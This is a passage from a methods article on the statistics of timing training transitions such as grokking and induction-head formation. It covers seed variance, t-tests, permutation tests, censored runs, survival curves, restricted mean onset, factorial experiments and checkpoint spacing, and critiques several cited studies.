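A paired t-test on the raw differences in onset gives p ≈ 0.25, because the difference for the slow third seed is much larger than the other two. On the log scale, the differences are nearly equal, with onset about 20% earlier for all three seeds, and the same test gives p ≈ 0.004.

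The spread between seeds often grows with the onset time. In one of Kataria's configurations, the mean onset was 1,060 steps and the standard deviation was 55. In a slower one, they were 11,060 and 1,503. Taking logarithms makes such spreads more similar, but here they remain unequal because the slower configuration also varies more relative to its mean (13.6% compared with 5.2%). As with the onset rule, researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

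### Testing with a handful of runs

**t-tests.** Welch's t-test is a good default for unpaired runs:

t = (mean T₁ − mean T₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Welch's t-test allows the two groups to have different spreads, which matters because an intervention can make onset more or less predictable. For paired runs, the t statistic is the mean of D divided by s_D/√n, where D is the difference in onset within a pair and s_D is the standard deviation of the n differences. With few runs, Welch's test depends on onset times being roughly normally distributed in each group, and the paired test depends on the differences being roughly normal. Bimodal outcomes violate these assumptions.

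**Permutation tests.** If the intervention has no effect, the labels "control" and "intervened" are arbitrary. A permutation test therefore reassigns the labels in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. For paired runs, it swaps the labels only within each pair. Normality is not required, but the number of possible reassignments limits how small the p-value can be:

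| Runs per condition | Smallest two-sided p, unpaired | Smallest two-sided p, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

Baherwani and colleagues trained language models from four initializations on synthetic sequences and then on text, and compared them with models that started from the same initial weights but saw only text. The models with the extra training learned to complete repeated phrases earlier, but they did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists earlier. With four pairs, a paired permutation test cannot reach p < 0.05 even if all four differences favour the intervention. Baherwani and colleagues caution that four seeds give limited statistical power.

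**Bootstrap intervals.** To estimate the uncertainty of an effect, a researcher can draw runs at random from each group, with replacement, keeping each group the same size, and recompute the effect thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. This works for medians and ratios as well as means. Paired runs have to stay together, and if the design crosses weight seeds with data-order seeds, the researcher has to resample both. The interval is too narrow when there are few runs. For the mean of five paired differences, it is only about 63% as wide as the interval from a t-test.

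**Several comparisons.** A study may test several interventions, measures or thresholds. If there is no real effect in any of ten independent tests, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives but can detect more effects. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and continues until it reaches the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.003, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, while the first two are significant under Holm. Both corrections have to cover every comparison a researcher tried, including those left out of the paper.

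### How many runs are enough?

The required number of runs depends on how large the shift is relative to the variation between seeds. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If both groups have about the same CV and δ is the relative shift a researcher wants to detect, the number of unpaired runs per condition is approximately

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (CV / δ)² ≈ 15.7 (CV / δ)²

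1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real.

Kataria's grokking sweep provides realistic values for the CV. The main experiment covered 384 configurations of small networks without attention, with one seed each. Kataria then reran ten configurations with five seeds and reports a median CV of 8% and a maximum of 18%. These values give the following numbers of runs per condition:

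| Shift in onset | CV of 8% | CV of 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 203 |
| 10% | 10 | 51 |
| 20% | 3 | 13 |

The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed for small groups, where a t-test needs one or two more. If pairing gave a correlation of 0.58, detecting a 10% shift would take about 22 pairs instead of 51 runs, but with a correlation of 0.23 it would still take 39 pairs.

Few studies train this many models. With three unpaired runs per condition, a researcher has 80% power only for shifts of at least about 25% if the CV is 8%, or shifts of at least about 55% if the CV is 18%. Three runs can still detect large effects. For example, according to Kataria's fitted formula, doubling the weight decay brings grokking forward by about 36%. But a non-significant result from three seeds is very weak evidence that an intervention did not move the transition.

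A CV estimated from five runs is imprecise. If onset times are normally distributed, an estimate of 18% is compatible with a true value from about 11% to 52%, so the number of runs needed to detect a 10% shift could range from about 18 to 420.

The stated maximum of 18% also conflicts with Kataria's table, which includes a configuration with a CV of 68%. That configuration grokked after only 350 steps on average, and one of its five runs did not grok. If the 68% figure is accurate, detecting a 10% shift would require more than 700 runs per condition. Another configuration has a CV of zero, probably because evaluations were too far apart to distinguish its five runs.

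Ootani's runs also suggest that a CV of 8% can be too low. At one setting, ten seeds made the transition between about epochs 320 and 760. If onsets are normally distributed, that range corresponds to a CV of roughly 25%, and detecting a 10% shift would take about 100 runs per condition. Estimating the CV from a small pilot with the actual model and task is safer than taking it from another paper, provided the researcher allows for the uncertainty in the pilot estimate.

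### The evidence that Muon speeds up grokking

The comparison in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* shows why a very small p-value can be weak evidence. The paper defines the grokking epoch as the first epoch with at least 95% held-out accuracy after training accuracy has levelled off near 100%. The mean grokking epoch is 153.09 for AdamW and 102.89 for Muon, but each mean combines runs from different tasks and from three versions of softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. A single two-sample t-test on all these runs gives t = 5.0175 and a reported p-value of 6.33 × 10⁻⁸.

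The reported t-statistic and p-value do not match. For t = 5.0175, a normal approximation gives a two-sided p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, eight times the reported value. The t-distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution, so the exact p-value must be larger than this, whatever the number of runs. Even a one-sided test would give at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. The discrepancy makes no practical difference to the result's significance, but either at least one of the numbers is wrong or they come from different tests.

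Pooling runs from different tasks is a more serious problem. The paper's table of datasets lists six tasks (the abstract mentions seven), including modular division, greatest common divisors and the parity of a binary number. These tasks can take very different amounts of training. If each optimizer has the same number of runs for every combination of task and softmax, pooling adds the differences between tasks to the noise, which usually makes the test too cautious, but it does not bias the difference in means.

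Pooling runs across tasks can make one optimizer look faster when it isn't, if the optimizers have different proportions of successful runs from each task. Suppose an easy task takes 50 epochs with either optimizer and a hard one takes 250. If all ten AdamW runs on each task succeed, their mean is 150 epochs. If all ten Muon runs succeed on the easy task but only four of ten succeed on the hard one, and the researcher drops the failures, Muon's mean is about 107. Muon then appears much faster, although it is no faster on either task and fails more often on the hard one. The paper mentions multiple runs per condition but does not report how many there were or how many failed to grok, so readers cannot rule this out.

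A better analysis would compare the optimizers within each combination of task and softmax, preferably as ratios so that slow tasks do not dominate, and average the results. A stratified permutation test does something similar by shuffling the optimizer labels only within each combination. Tang and colleagues used stratified permutation tests in their experiments on whether one model's preferences transfer to another.

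The right test also depends on whether the claim is about these six tasks or about grokking in general. More runs per task reduce the uncertainty about these tasks, but for a general claim the tasks are themselves a sample of only six. If Muon were faster on all six, a sign test would give p = 0.03, which is much weaker evidence than p = 6.33 × 10⁻⁸.

The paper also does not state the learning rates, and more seeds would not fix this. A poorly chosen learning rate for AdamW would slow all of its runs, and each slow run would strengthen the t-test result in Muon's favor. The direction of the result is still plausible, because other experiments with several seeds on a single task also found that standard Muon grokked sooner than AdamW. But Muon's average lead of 50 epochs depends on this mixture of tasks and settings, and the p-value does not measure how well it would carry over to other tasks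 and settings.

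## Runs that never make the transition, and checkpoints that are far apart

Tests that compare onset times across seeds assume that every run has a known onset. Some runs have none, because training ended before the transition. Even a run that made the transition did so somewhere between two checkpoints, and nobody observed the exact step. Statisticians call such data censored. Wang, Li and Reddy (2017), in *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, distinguish three cases, which look like this for an onset time T:

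| Kind of censoring | What happened | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The run ended at step C without a transition | T > C |
| Interval | The transition lies between checkpoints a and b | a < T ≤ b |
| Left | The first checkpoint, b, is already past the transition | T ≤ b |

It isn't always obvious whether an onset is left-censored or interval-censored. Aoyama and colleagues decided against using the OLMo models because their first public checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, by which time induction heads had probably formed. If they had, the onset would be left-censored. But by Howe's measure, OLMo began to copy repeated sequences between 8 and 12 billion tokens, which makes the onset interval-censored and usable, if imprecise.

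### Averaging only the runs that succeed

Researchers commonly leave out right-censored runs and average the onsets of the rest. This gives the mean onset among runs that made the transition within the horizon H, the number of steps observed, so a method that rarely produces the transition can still look fast.

*The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* contains a clear case. One of its variants, "spectral-only", keeps Muon's scaling factor but skips the step that gives the update equal strength in every direction. These are the results at a learning rate of 0.0003, with four seeds per optimizer:

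| Optimizer | Seeds that reached 95% | Their mean first crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-only | 1 of 4 | 4,775 |
| Muon, one iteration, no scaling | 4 of 4 | 4,875 |
| Standard Muon | 4 of 4 | 5,481 |
| Muon, five iterations, no scaling | 4 of 4 | 5,925 |
| AdamW | 3 of 4 | 6,750 |

Spectral-only has the lowest mean onset in the table, but that mean comes from a single run. The study calls it unreliable and does not rank Spectral-only first.

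The failed runs can still give a lower bound on spectral-only's mean onset, even though the study gives no run length for this sweep. AdamW's mean sustained crossing at this learning rate was 7,633 steps, so at least one run lasted that long. If all runs were equally long, the three failures had onsets later than step 7,633, and the spectral-only mean is at least (4,775 + 3 × 7,633)/4, or about 6,900 steps. That bound is roughly 1,000 steps slower than the variant with five iterations and no scaling, which had seemed 1,150 steps slower than spectral-only when the failures were left out. Four seeds are still very few, and Fisher's exact test, which compares two success rates, gives p = 0.14 for 1 of 4 against 4 of 4.

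Leaving out failures can also make a real advantage look smaller. In the sweeps of *Post-Grokking Collapse*, AdamW's successful runs took 2.3 times as long to grok as Muon's on average. All nine Muon configurations grokked, but only seven of the eleven AdamW configurations did. Counting each of the four failures as 100,000 steps, the full training budget, raises AdamW's mean from 30,486 to about 55,800 steps and the ratio to 4.3. Neither ratio compares the optimizers fairly, because the sweeps covered different settings.

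A censored run still supports a lower bound. With four layers, Muon grokked at step 52,600 and AdamW had not grokked when its run ended at step 300,000, so AdamW took at least 5.7 times as long. This bound depends on when the run was stopped as well as on the optimizer. If the run had ended at step 100,000, the bound would have been 1.9. It also depends on the onset rule, which requires accuracy to stay above 95% for five evaluations. AdamW's accuracy reached 96.7% but never stayed above 95% for that long, so the run would not be censored under a first-crossing rule.

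Some questions justify leaving runs out. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tests the order of two events within a run, and one of them is reaching 95% accuracy on held-out data, so the test can only use runs that grokked. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* selects runs before intervening on them. Of 1,000 unmodified runs on its first task, 177 ended with at least 95% accuracy and 105 met all its criteria. The study applied its pulses of weight decay to the first 30 of these 105. Because the selection came before the pulses, it cannot favour one pulse over another. However, the results apply only to the roughly one in ten runs that grok cleanly without intervention, and they cannot show whether a pulse would make a run grok that otherwise wouldn't.

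### Survival curves

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study the time until death or relapse, keeps every run in the calculation. Its basic quantity is the survival function

S(t) = P(T > t)

which here is the probability that a run has not yet made the transition at step t. A curve that falls early means early transitions.

If all runs last equally long, the estimate of S(t) is the share of runs still waiting at step t. If some ended early, the Kaplan–Meier estimator makes use of them for as long as they lasted:

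Ŝ(t) = Π (1 − d_j / r_j), over all onset times t_j ≤ t

where d_j is the number of runs that make the transition at t_j. The number at risk, r_j, counts the runs that were still training and still waiting just before t_j.

In an invented example with five runs, three make the transition at steps 3,000, 6,000 and 8,000, one crashes at step 5,000 before making it, and one still hasn't made it by step 10,000. All five runs, including the one that later crashes, are at risk at step 3,000, so the curve falls to 4/5 = 0.80. By step 6,000 the crashed run has dropped out and only three runs are at risk, so the curve falls to 0.80 × 2/3 ≈ 0.53. At step 8,000 one of the two remaining runs makes the transition, and the curve halves to about 0.27.

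The estimator assumes that censoring is independent of onset, meaning that a run that ended early was as likely to make the transition at any later step as the runs that continued. This holds when every run is stopped at the same step, but not when a run is stopped because its loss looked unpromising. It may also fail when a run crashes, if the instability that caused the crash would also have delayed the transition.

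### The log-rank test

The log-rank test compares two survival curves. At each onset time in either group, it asks how many of the transitions would have come from the intervened group if the intervention had no effect. If r_1j of the r_j runs at risk are intervened runs, the expected number is

e_j = d_j · r_1j / r_j

The test adds up the differences between the observed number, d_1j, and the expected number:

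Z = Σ (d_1j − e_j) / √(Σ v_j)

v_j = d_j · (r_1j / r_j) · (1 − r_1j / r_j) · (r_j − d_j) / (r_j − 1)

Without an effect, Z is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1.

In one experiment by Hampton and colleagues, all ten runs of the Sphere+Fourier transformer crossed 95% accuracy long before the first run of the standard baseline did, and only two of the ten baseline runs crossed within 50,000 epochs. The expected numbers of Sphere+Fourier runs for the first ten crossings are 10/20, 9/19 and so on down to 1/11, which add up to about 3.3. The observed number is 10, so Z is about 4.7 if no two runs cross at the same checkpoint. With so few runs, a permutation test is safer than the normal approximation. Only 2 of the 184,756 ways to assign the labels give a result this extreme, so p is about 0.00001.

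The test requires independent censoring in both groups and is most powerful when the hazards are proportional. The hazard is the rate at which runs make the transition among those that have not yet made it, and hazards are proportional when the intervention multiplies this rate by the same factor throughout training. Sharp transitions often violate this condition. If an intervention moves the onset from about step 10,000 to about step 5,000 in every run, the hazard near step 5,000 is very high in the intervened group and almost zero in the control group, and later there are no intervened runs left to compare. The test still detects such a shift, but no single hazard ratio describes it. If an intervention speeds up some runs and prevents the transition in others, the early surplus of transitions and the later deficit partly cancel in the sum, and the test may miss both effects.

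### Restricted mean onset time

Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, proposed a summary for clinical trials that does not require proportional hazards. For training runs, it is the restricted mean onset time:

μ(H) = E[min(T, H)] = ∫₀ᴴ S(t) dt

A run that makes the transition before the horizon contributes its onset, and every other run contributes H. The integral is the area under the survival curve, and the difference between two groups is the signed area between their curves. If a run ended before the horizon, researchers can use the Kaplan–Meier curve for S, as *Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs* does for patients with short follow-up. In the example with five runs, the area up to step 10,000 is 7,000 steps. Discarding the crashed run would give 6,750, and treating the crash as that run's onset would give 6,400.

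For Hampton and colleagues' baseline, two runs crossed at a mean of 44,100 epochs and eight did not cross by epoch 50,000:

μ(50,000) = (2 × 44,100 + 8 × 50,000) / 10 = 48,820

Baseline runs went an average of 48,820 of their first 50,000 epochs without making the transition. This figure is not an estimate of the mean onset, which could be far later.

The answer depends on the horizon. The two successful runs had a standard deviation of 6,081, which implies crossings at epochs 39,800 and 48,400, so the calculation can be repeated for earlier horizons:

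| Horizon | Baseline | Sphere+Fourier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 720 | 29,280 |
| 40,000 | 39,980 | 720 | 39,260 |
| 50,000 | 48,820 | 720 | 48,100 |

The difference grows almost as fast as the horizon because most baseline runs have not yet crossed. At 100,000 epochs it could range from about 48,100, if the other eight runs crossed right after epoch 50,000, to 88,100, if none of them crossed.

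The choice of horizon can change which configuration comes out ahead. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* notes that the difference in restricted means can change sign if the survival curves cross. Two other configurations from the same study show this. In the first, nine of ten runs made the transition, at a mean of 911 epochs, and one never did. In the second, all ten made it, at a mean of 4,500. With a horizon of 20,000 epochs, the restricted means are 2,820 and 4,500, so the first configuration is ahead. With the actual horizon of 50,000, they are 5,820 and 4,500, so the second is ahead. The order changes at a horizon of about 36,800 epochs, beyond which the one failed run raises the first configuration's mean above the second's.

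Researchers should therefore fix one horizon for both groups in advance, and it cannot be longer than the shortest planned run. If the restricted mean is the main result, a plot of the two survival curves lets readers see how a different horizon would have changed it.

### Success rate and timing

When all runs share a horizon, the restricted mean combines two quantities:

μ(H) = p · m + (1 − p) · H

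where p is the share of runs that made the transition and m is their mean onset. Very different values of p and m can give the same μ, and an intervention can improve one while making the other worse. Hampton and colleagues' experiments with deeper networks show how much this matters. Each group has ten runs and a horizon of 50,000 epochs:

| Layers | Baseline: crossed, mean of those | Sphere+Fourier: crossed, mean of those | Restricted means |
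|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10, at 13,060 | 3, at 3,667 | 13,060 and 36,100 |
| 7 | 10, at 9,660 | 7, at 9,143 | 9,660 and 21,400 |
| 8 | 9, at 8,267 | 3, at 7,533 | 12,440 and 37,260 |
| 9 | 9, at 14,378 | 2, at 3,800 | 17,940 and 40,760 |

Sphere+Fourier appears faster than the baseline at all four depths when only successful runs are averaged, but slower at all four by restricted mean. With three layers, a few Sphere+Fourier runs generalize early, but most have not generalized by epoch 50,000. Readers can't see this from either mean without also knowing how many runs generalized.

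No Sphere+Fourier run crossed with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers, so the restricted mean at each of these depths is exactly 50,000, whatever the true onsets are. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) points out that a ratio involving such a group compares the other group with the length of the observation window. At ten layers, for example, the ratio of 50,000 to the baseline's 16,620 shows only that Sphere+Fourier took at least three times as long on average.

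A success rate estimated from ten runs has a large uncertainty. If 2 of 10 runs succeed, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. The rate also depends on how long the runs are trained. Kataria notes that near the boundary between settings where networks grok and settings where they do not, chance can decide whether a network generalizes within the budget of 150,000 steps.

If more than half of the runs succeed, the median is a useful alternative. Failures count as later than every observed onset, so the median doesn't depend on the exact horizon. For the baseline, where only 2 of 10 runs crossed, we can conclude only that the median onset is later than epoch 50,000.

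### Which changes sped up grokking?

Hampton and colleagues trained 960 small transformers in 13 groups of experiments, most of them on addition modulo 113 with 30% of the table as training data. To separate the changes that make up Sphere+Fourier, they ran a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of a set of changes. Four changes, each present or absent, give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and they trained ten seeds of each:

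- Projection rescales the network's internal vectors to length one after each operation.
- Readout normalization gives every row of weights in the output layer length one.
- The logit scale multiplies the output by 10 instead of 1.
- Weight decay is 1 or 0.

The embeddings started from random values in all 160 runs, without the waves that Sphere+Fourier normally starts with. The cells show how many of ten runs crossed 95%, followed by the restricted mean:

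| Readout normalized | Logit scale | Weight decay | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 0 | 0; 50,000 | 0; 50,000 |
| No | 10 | 0 | 0; 50,000 | 0; 50,000 |
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 0; 50,000 | 9; 5,820 |
| Yes | 10 | 0 | 0; 50,000 | 10; 1,240 |
| No | 1 | 1 | 2; 48,820 | 10; 4,500 |
| No | 10 | 1 | 10; 21,900 | 10; 2,760 |
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 10; 24,680 | 10; 660 |
| Yes | 10 | 1 | 10; 9,420 | 10; 820 |

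The effect of projection depends on the other settings. Without weight decay, projection made no visible difference unless the readout was also normalized. In that case, ten runs failed without projection, and nine or ten succeeded early with it. With weight decay, most networks generalized even without projection, but much later. Among successful runs, the mean onset without projection was 8 to 37 times the mean with it. One of the four ratios, 9.8, probably understates the difference because only two runs succeeded without projection, compared with ten with it.

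Projection appeared to do nothing in the first row but appeared essential in the fourth, so testing it in only one of those rows would have been misleading. The experiment also cannot show that the geometry of the vectors matters because, as Hampton and colleagues point out, projection also changes the size of the signal that enters the readout.

Initializing the embeddings with waves sped up the transition but was not necessary for it. The complete Sphere+Fourier configuration crossed at a mean of 720 epochs, compared with 1,240 without the waves. The speed-up did not occur on every task. Sphere+Fourier succeeded in ten of ten runs on multiplication modulo 113 but in one of ten on subtraction. That run crossed at epoch 7,200, so the mean for subtraction is also based on a single success.

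### One hundred runs over five data splits

The factorial experiment used a single split of the table into training and held-out examples. To test whether the result depended on that split, Hampton and colleagues trained the baseline and the complete Sphere+Fourier configuration, each with one and with two layers, on five splits with five model seeds per split, for a total of 100 runs. They preregistered the outcome as the first checkpoint with held-out accuracy above 95% and trained every run to epoch 50,000, so later relapses are visible too.

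| | Baseline, 1 layer | Sphere+Fourier, 1 layer | Baseline, 2 layers | Sphere+Fourier, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed 95% | 8 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Mean of those | 37,350 | 768 | 18,368 | 1,608 |
| Restricted mean | 45,952 | 768 | 18,368 | 1,608 |
| Fell back later | 0 | 1 | 22 | 7 |
| Above 95% at the end | 8 | 25 | 23 | 20 |

For each pair of runs with the same split and model seed, the advantage of Sphere+Fourier is min(T, 50,000) for the baseline minus min(T, 50,000) for Sphere+Fourier. The mean advantage was 45,184 epochs with one layer (95% interval 39,480 to 49,128) and 16,760 epochs with two layers (95% interval 13,552 to 19,936). The mean advantage was positive for every split at both depths.

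The interval comes from a two-factor bootstrap. The 25 differences at each depth form a grid with one row per split and one column per model seed. They are not independent, because differences in the same row share their data and those in the same column share a model seed. Drawing 25 differences at random would ignore this and usually give too narrow an interval. The two-factor version works as follows:

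1. Draw five splits with replacement, and separately draw five model seeds with replacement.
2. Take the difference for every combination of a drawn split and a drawn seed, and average the 25 values.
3. Repeat this 20,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

Drawing more bootstrap resamples does not add data. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons* notes that three seeds allow only ten distinct resamples. Five allow 126, so resampling both splits and seeds gives about 16,000 combinations (126 × 126), all built from the same five splits and five seeds. As a rough check on the two-layer result, a t-interval computed from only the five split averages runs from about 13,400 to 20,100 epochs, almost the same as the bootstrap interval.

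Seventeen of the 25 one-layer baseline runs never crossed within 50,000 epochs, so the measured advantage could not have exceeded 50,000 − 768 = 49,232 epochs. The upper end of the one-layer interval is close to that ceiling. The interval describes only the time saved within the first 50,000 epochs, and the full delay in the baseline is larger by an unknown amount. With two layers, every run crossed, so the restricted mean is an ordinary mean.

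The comparison is less clear-cut after the crossing. With two layers, held-out accuracy later fell back to 95% or below at some checkpoint in 22 baseline runs and 7 Sphere+Fourier runs, even though the Sphere+Fourier runs crossed much earlier and had more time to fall back. But 23 baseline runs were above the threshold at the end, compared with 20 Sphere+Fourier runs. Training accuracy also dropped in 19 of the 22 baseline runs that fell back, while in 6 of the 7 Sphere+Fourier runs only held-out accuracy dropped. The five Sphere+Fourier runs that ended below the threshold still fitted their training data perfectly.

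The difference between 23 and 20 is weak evidence that the solution is less stable under Sphere+Fourier. In four pairs only the baseline finished above the threshold, and in one pair only Sphere+Fourier did. If neither is better, a split at least that uneven has a probability of 0.375. Hampton and colleagues also specified the relapse analysis after seeing how the runs ended, and present it as descriptive. The early crossing, by contrast, is well established for these shallow networks.

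### The smallest shift that a grid can resolve

Hampton and colleagues measured accuracy every 200 epochs, so a recorded onset of 800 means that the network crossed the threshold after epoch 600 and by epoch 800, assuming that accuracy did not briefly rise and fall in between. Suppose two runs use the same grid with spacing Δ, and their recorded onsets differ by k intervals. The true difference then lies between

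(k − 1) · Δ and (k + 1) · Δ

If both runs have the same recorded onset, the true shift could be almost one checkpoint interval, Δ, in either direction. If the recorded onsets differ by one interval, the run with the earlier onset certainly transitioned first, but the shift could be anything from just above zero to just below 2Δ. For a single pair of runs, Δ is therefore the smallest shift that is certain to produce different recorded onsets.

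Averaging over several seeds can detect shifts smaller than the checkpoint spacing Δ. If the onsets are spread over several intervals, a shift of Δ/4 moves about a quarter of the recorded onsets to the next checkpoint, so the mean moves by about Δ/4. With n runs per group, rounding onsets to checkpoints adds an error of roughly Δ/√(6n) to the difference in means, or 26 epochs for ten runs per group with checkpoints 200 epochs apart. Averaging doesn't help if all the onsets fall in the same interval.

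Variation between seeds often limits precision more than checkpoint spacing does. When Hampton and colleagues started the embeddings with five random sets of waves, the mean onsets ranged from 760 to 880 epochs, compared with 720 for the usual set. They do not interpret differences of this size because they measured onset on a 200-epoch grid. The standard deviations of around 200 epochs would be enough reason on their own, since they give a standard error of about 100 epochs for the difference between two groups of ten runs.

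Fixed checkpoint spacing is coarser relative to onset when the transition comes early. An interval of 200 epochs is less than 0.5% of an onset at epoch 44,100 but 28% of one at epoch 720. If the effect is a ratio, increasing the spacing as training goes on makes more sense. When each checkpoint comes 10% later than the one before, 74 checkpoints cover steps 100 to 100,000, and any change of 10% or more in onset shows up. An even grid with the same precision at step 100 would need about 10,000 checkpoints.

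Aoyama and colleagues increased the spacing between checkpoints in steps when they studied induction heads. Their 30 checkpoints are 1 million tokens apart between 1 and 10 million, 10 million apart up to 100 million, and 100 million apart up to a billion. Precision drops each time the spacing increases. An onset at 95 million tokens lies in an interval about 10% wide, while one at 127 million tokens, the average for batches of 128 sequences, lies between checkpoints at 100 and 200 million. The checkpoints can therefore show that the onset is later for batches of 128 than for batches of 16, where it comes at 53 million tokens, but they could miss a further shift of 20% or 30%.

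The onset rule takes the first knot of a fitted piecewise-linear curve, so it can return a time between two checkpoints. This precision comes partly from assuming that the curve consists of straight segments. If the whole rise happens between two checkpoints, many knot positions fit equally well.

The usual rule is to date an onset to the first checkpoint that shows it, which is late by half an interval on average. The error cancels if both runs use the same even grid. If the control run has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and the intervened run has one every 100, the intervened run's onset will look about 450 steps too early relative to the control's. Dating each onset to the middle of its interval removes this bias on average. The choice of date can change a study's conclusions. In a medical example from *Data-driven simulations to assess the impact of study imperfections in time-to-event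 analyses*, recent use of a sedative raised the estimated rate of cognitive impairment by 47% with midpoints and by 21% with the date of the visit that revealed it, and only the midpoint estimate was statistically significant.

Midpoints are still guesses, and *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* warns that treating them as exact times can bias a survival curve when intervals are long and can make its standard errors too small. Turnbull's method estimates the curve directly from the intervals, and *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval-Censored Data* compares it with both shortcuts.

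### Collapses between checkpoints

Widely spaced checkpoints can miss a short event. If accuracy collapses for L steps and then recovers, the probability that a checkpoint falls within the collapse is L/Δ, where Δ is the checkpoint spacing and L is smaller than Δ. A 10-step collapse has a 10% chance of appearing on a 100-step grid and a 5% chance on a 200-step grid. Counts of relapses, including those of Hampton and colleagues, are therefore lower bounds. A sustained crossing is also likely to look earlier on a coarse grid, because the grid misses some of the dips that would have delayed it.

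*Post-Grokking Collapse* shows that evaluating a network only every 100 steps can miss failures. In its later experiments, training accuracy was checked after every update, and held-out accuracy was measured every 100 steps and whenever training accuracy fell below 90%. One collapse that first appeared in the original log at step 17,500 was already present at step 17,494. For another seed, the original log missed several brief early failures. In five runs with a reduced learning rate, the denser monitoring recorded 483 evaluations below 95%, of which only 82 fell on the 100-step grid. The extra evaluations are concentrated in the failures, so these counts do not measure the share of time a network spent below the threshold. Because the original and later runs were monitored differently, the paper compares only whether each seed ever failed, not how often.

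After a coarse run, researchers can sometimes recover the missing detail by restarting from the last checkpoint before the event and evaluating every step. For Hampton and colleagues' grid, this would take at most 200 extra epochs per run. The restart has to restore the weights, the optimizer's state and the random-number generator's state, and it should use the same hardware and software. *Post-Grokking Collapse* reports two older, incompletely recorded continuations from a checkpoint at step 44,000. Their logged losses were identical at the start but differed ten steps later.

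## Five intervention studies on transformers, examined choice by choice

Five studies on transformers show how much the choice of measure, onset rule, time axis and number of seeds limits what a researcher can claim. Olsson and colleagues (2022) changed the architecture. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) added a penalty to the loss. Singh and colleagues (2024) clamped activations. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, and Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, intervened on the training data during short windows.

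| Study | Main measure | Onset rule | Time axis | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | In-context learning score | None; a band based on the score's derivative | Tokens | One run per model |
| Chen and colleagues | Syntax in attention, accuracy on grammar | Greatest acceleration | Steps | Three |
| Singh and colleagues | Training loss | None | Iterations | No count in the main text |
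| Lee and colleagues | Highest induction score of any head | None | Steps | One |
| Chen, Luo and Pan | Prefix-matching score | None in the main text | Steps | Pythia's original seeds, with seed checks in an appendix |

Only one of the five states an onset rule. In the others, "earlier" and "later" mostly describe how the plotted curves look.

### Induction in a single layer

Olsson and colleagues call their modified architecture "smeared keys", because each key blends information from two neighbouring tokens. They trained one-layer and two-layer versions, each with an unmodified control model.

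The experiment could have contradicted the hypothesis that induction heads produce most of the sudden gain in in-context learning. If the hypothesis is right, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show that gain, and deeper models might show it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the gain should come early and the rest at the usual time. The gain appeared in the one-layer model and came earlier in the two-layer model, as the hypothesis predicts.

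The one-layer result is the stronger of the two. An ordinary one-layer model shows no transition, so the result doesn't depend on an onset rule or a small difference in timing. Because a one-layer model can't combine heads across layers, the result also counts against an alternative explanation in the paper, that the real event is the network learning to combine heads in this way, which would make many mechanisms possible at once.

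The evidence that the transition came earlier with smeared keys is a single pair of two-layer runs. The paper mentions "two-layer and larger models" but presents no larger smeared-key models. Olsson and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, which is often enough to locate the small models' transitions between about 1 and 3 billion tokens. Both runs saw the same data in the same order, but nobody knows how far the onset would have moved with different initial weights, so the size of the shift is uncertain. The learning rate was also still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, and a different warm-up might have given a different shift.

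Smeared keys help any head that can use the previous token, whether or not it performs induction. The safest conclusion is that putting the previous token into the keys is enough to give a one-layer model the abrupt gain. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

### A penalty on syntactic attention

Chen and colleagues studied masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words and can use the text on both sides. During training, some heads in these models specialize in grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. The researchers measured this specialization by deriving a parse of each sentence from the attention weights and counting how often it linked a word to the right partner. Their behavioural measure was accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable,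 so guessing gives 50%.

They trained 12-layer models with the loss

L = L_MLM + λ · Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

where L_MLM is the ordinary loss, the sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the highest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it.

In ordinary runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 with every seed. Parse accuracy jumped at the start of this drop, and BLiMP accuracy began its own abrupt rise later in it. Chen and colleagues dated both events with the rule

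T = the t that maximizes [m(t + Δ) − m(t)] − [m(t) − m(t − Δ)]

This rule finds the sharpest upward bend in the curve. A loss curve falls, so its sign has to be flipped, or the rule finds the end of the drop. On a logistic curve with a small Δ, the bend comes at 21% of the rise, about 1.3w before the midpoint, so stretching the transition makes the onset earlier.

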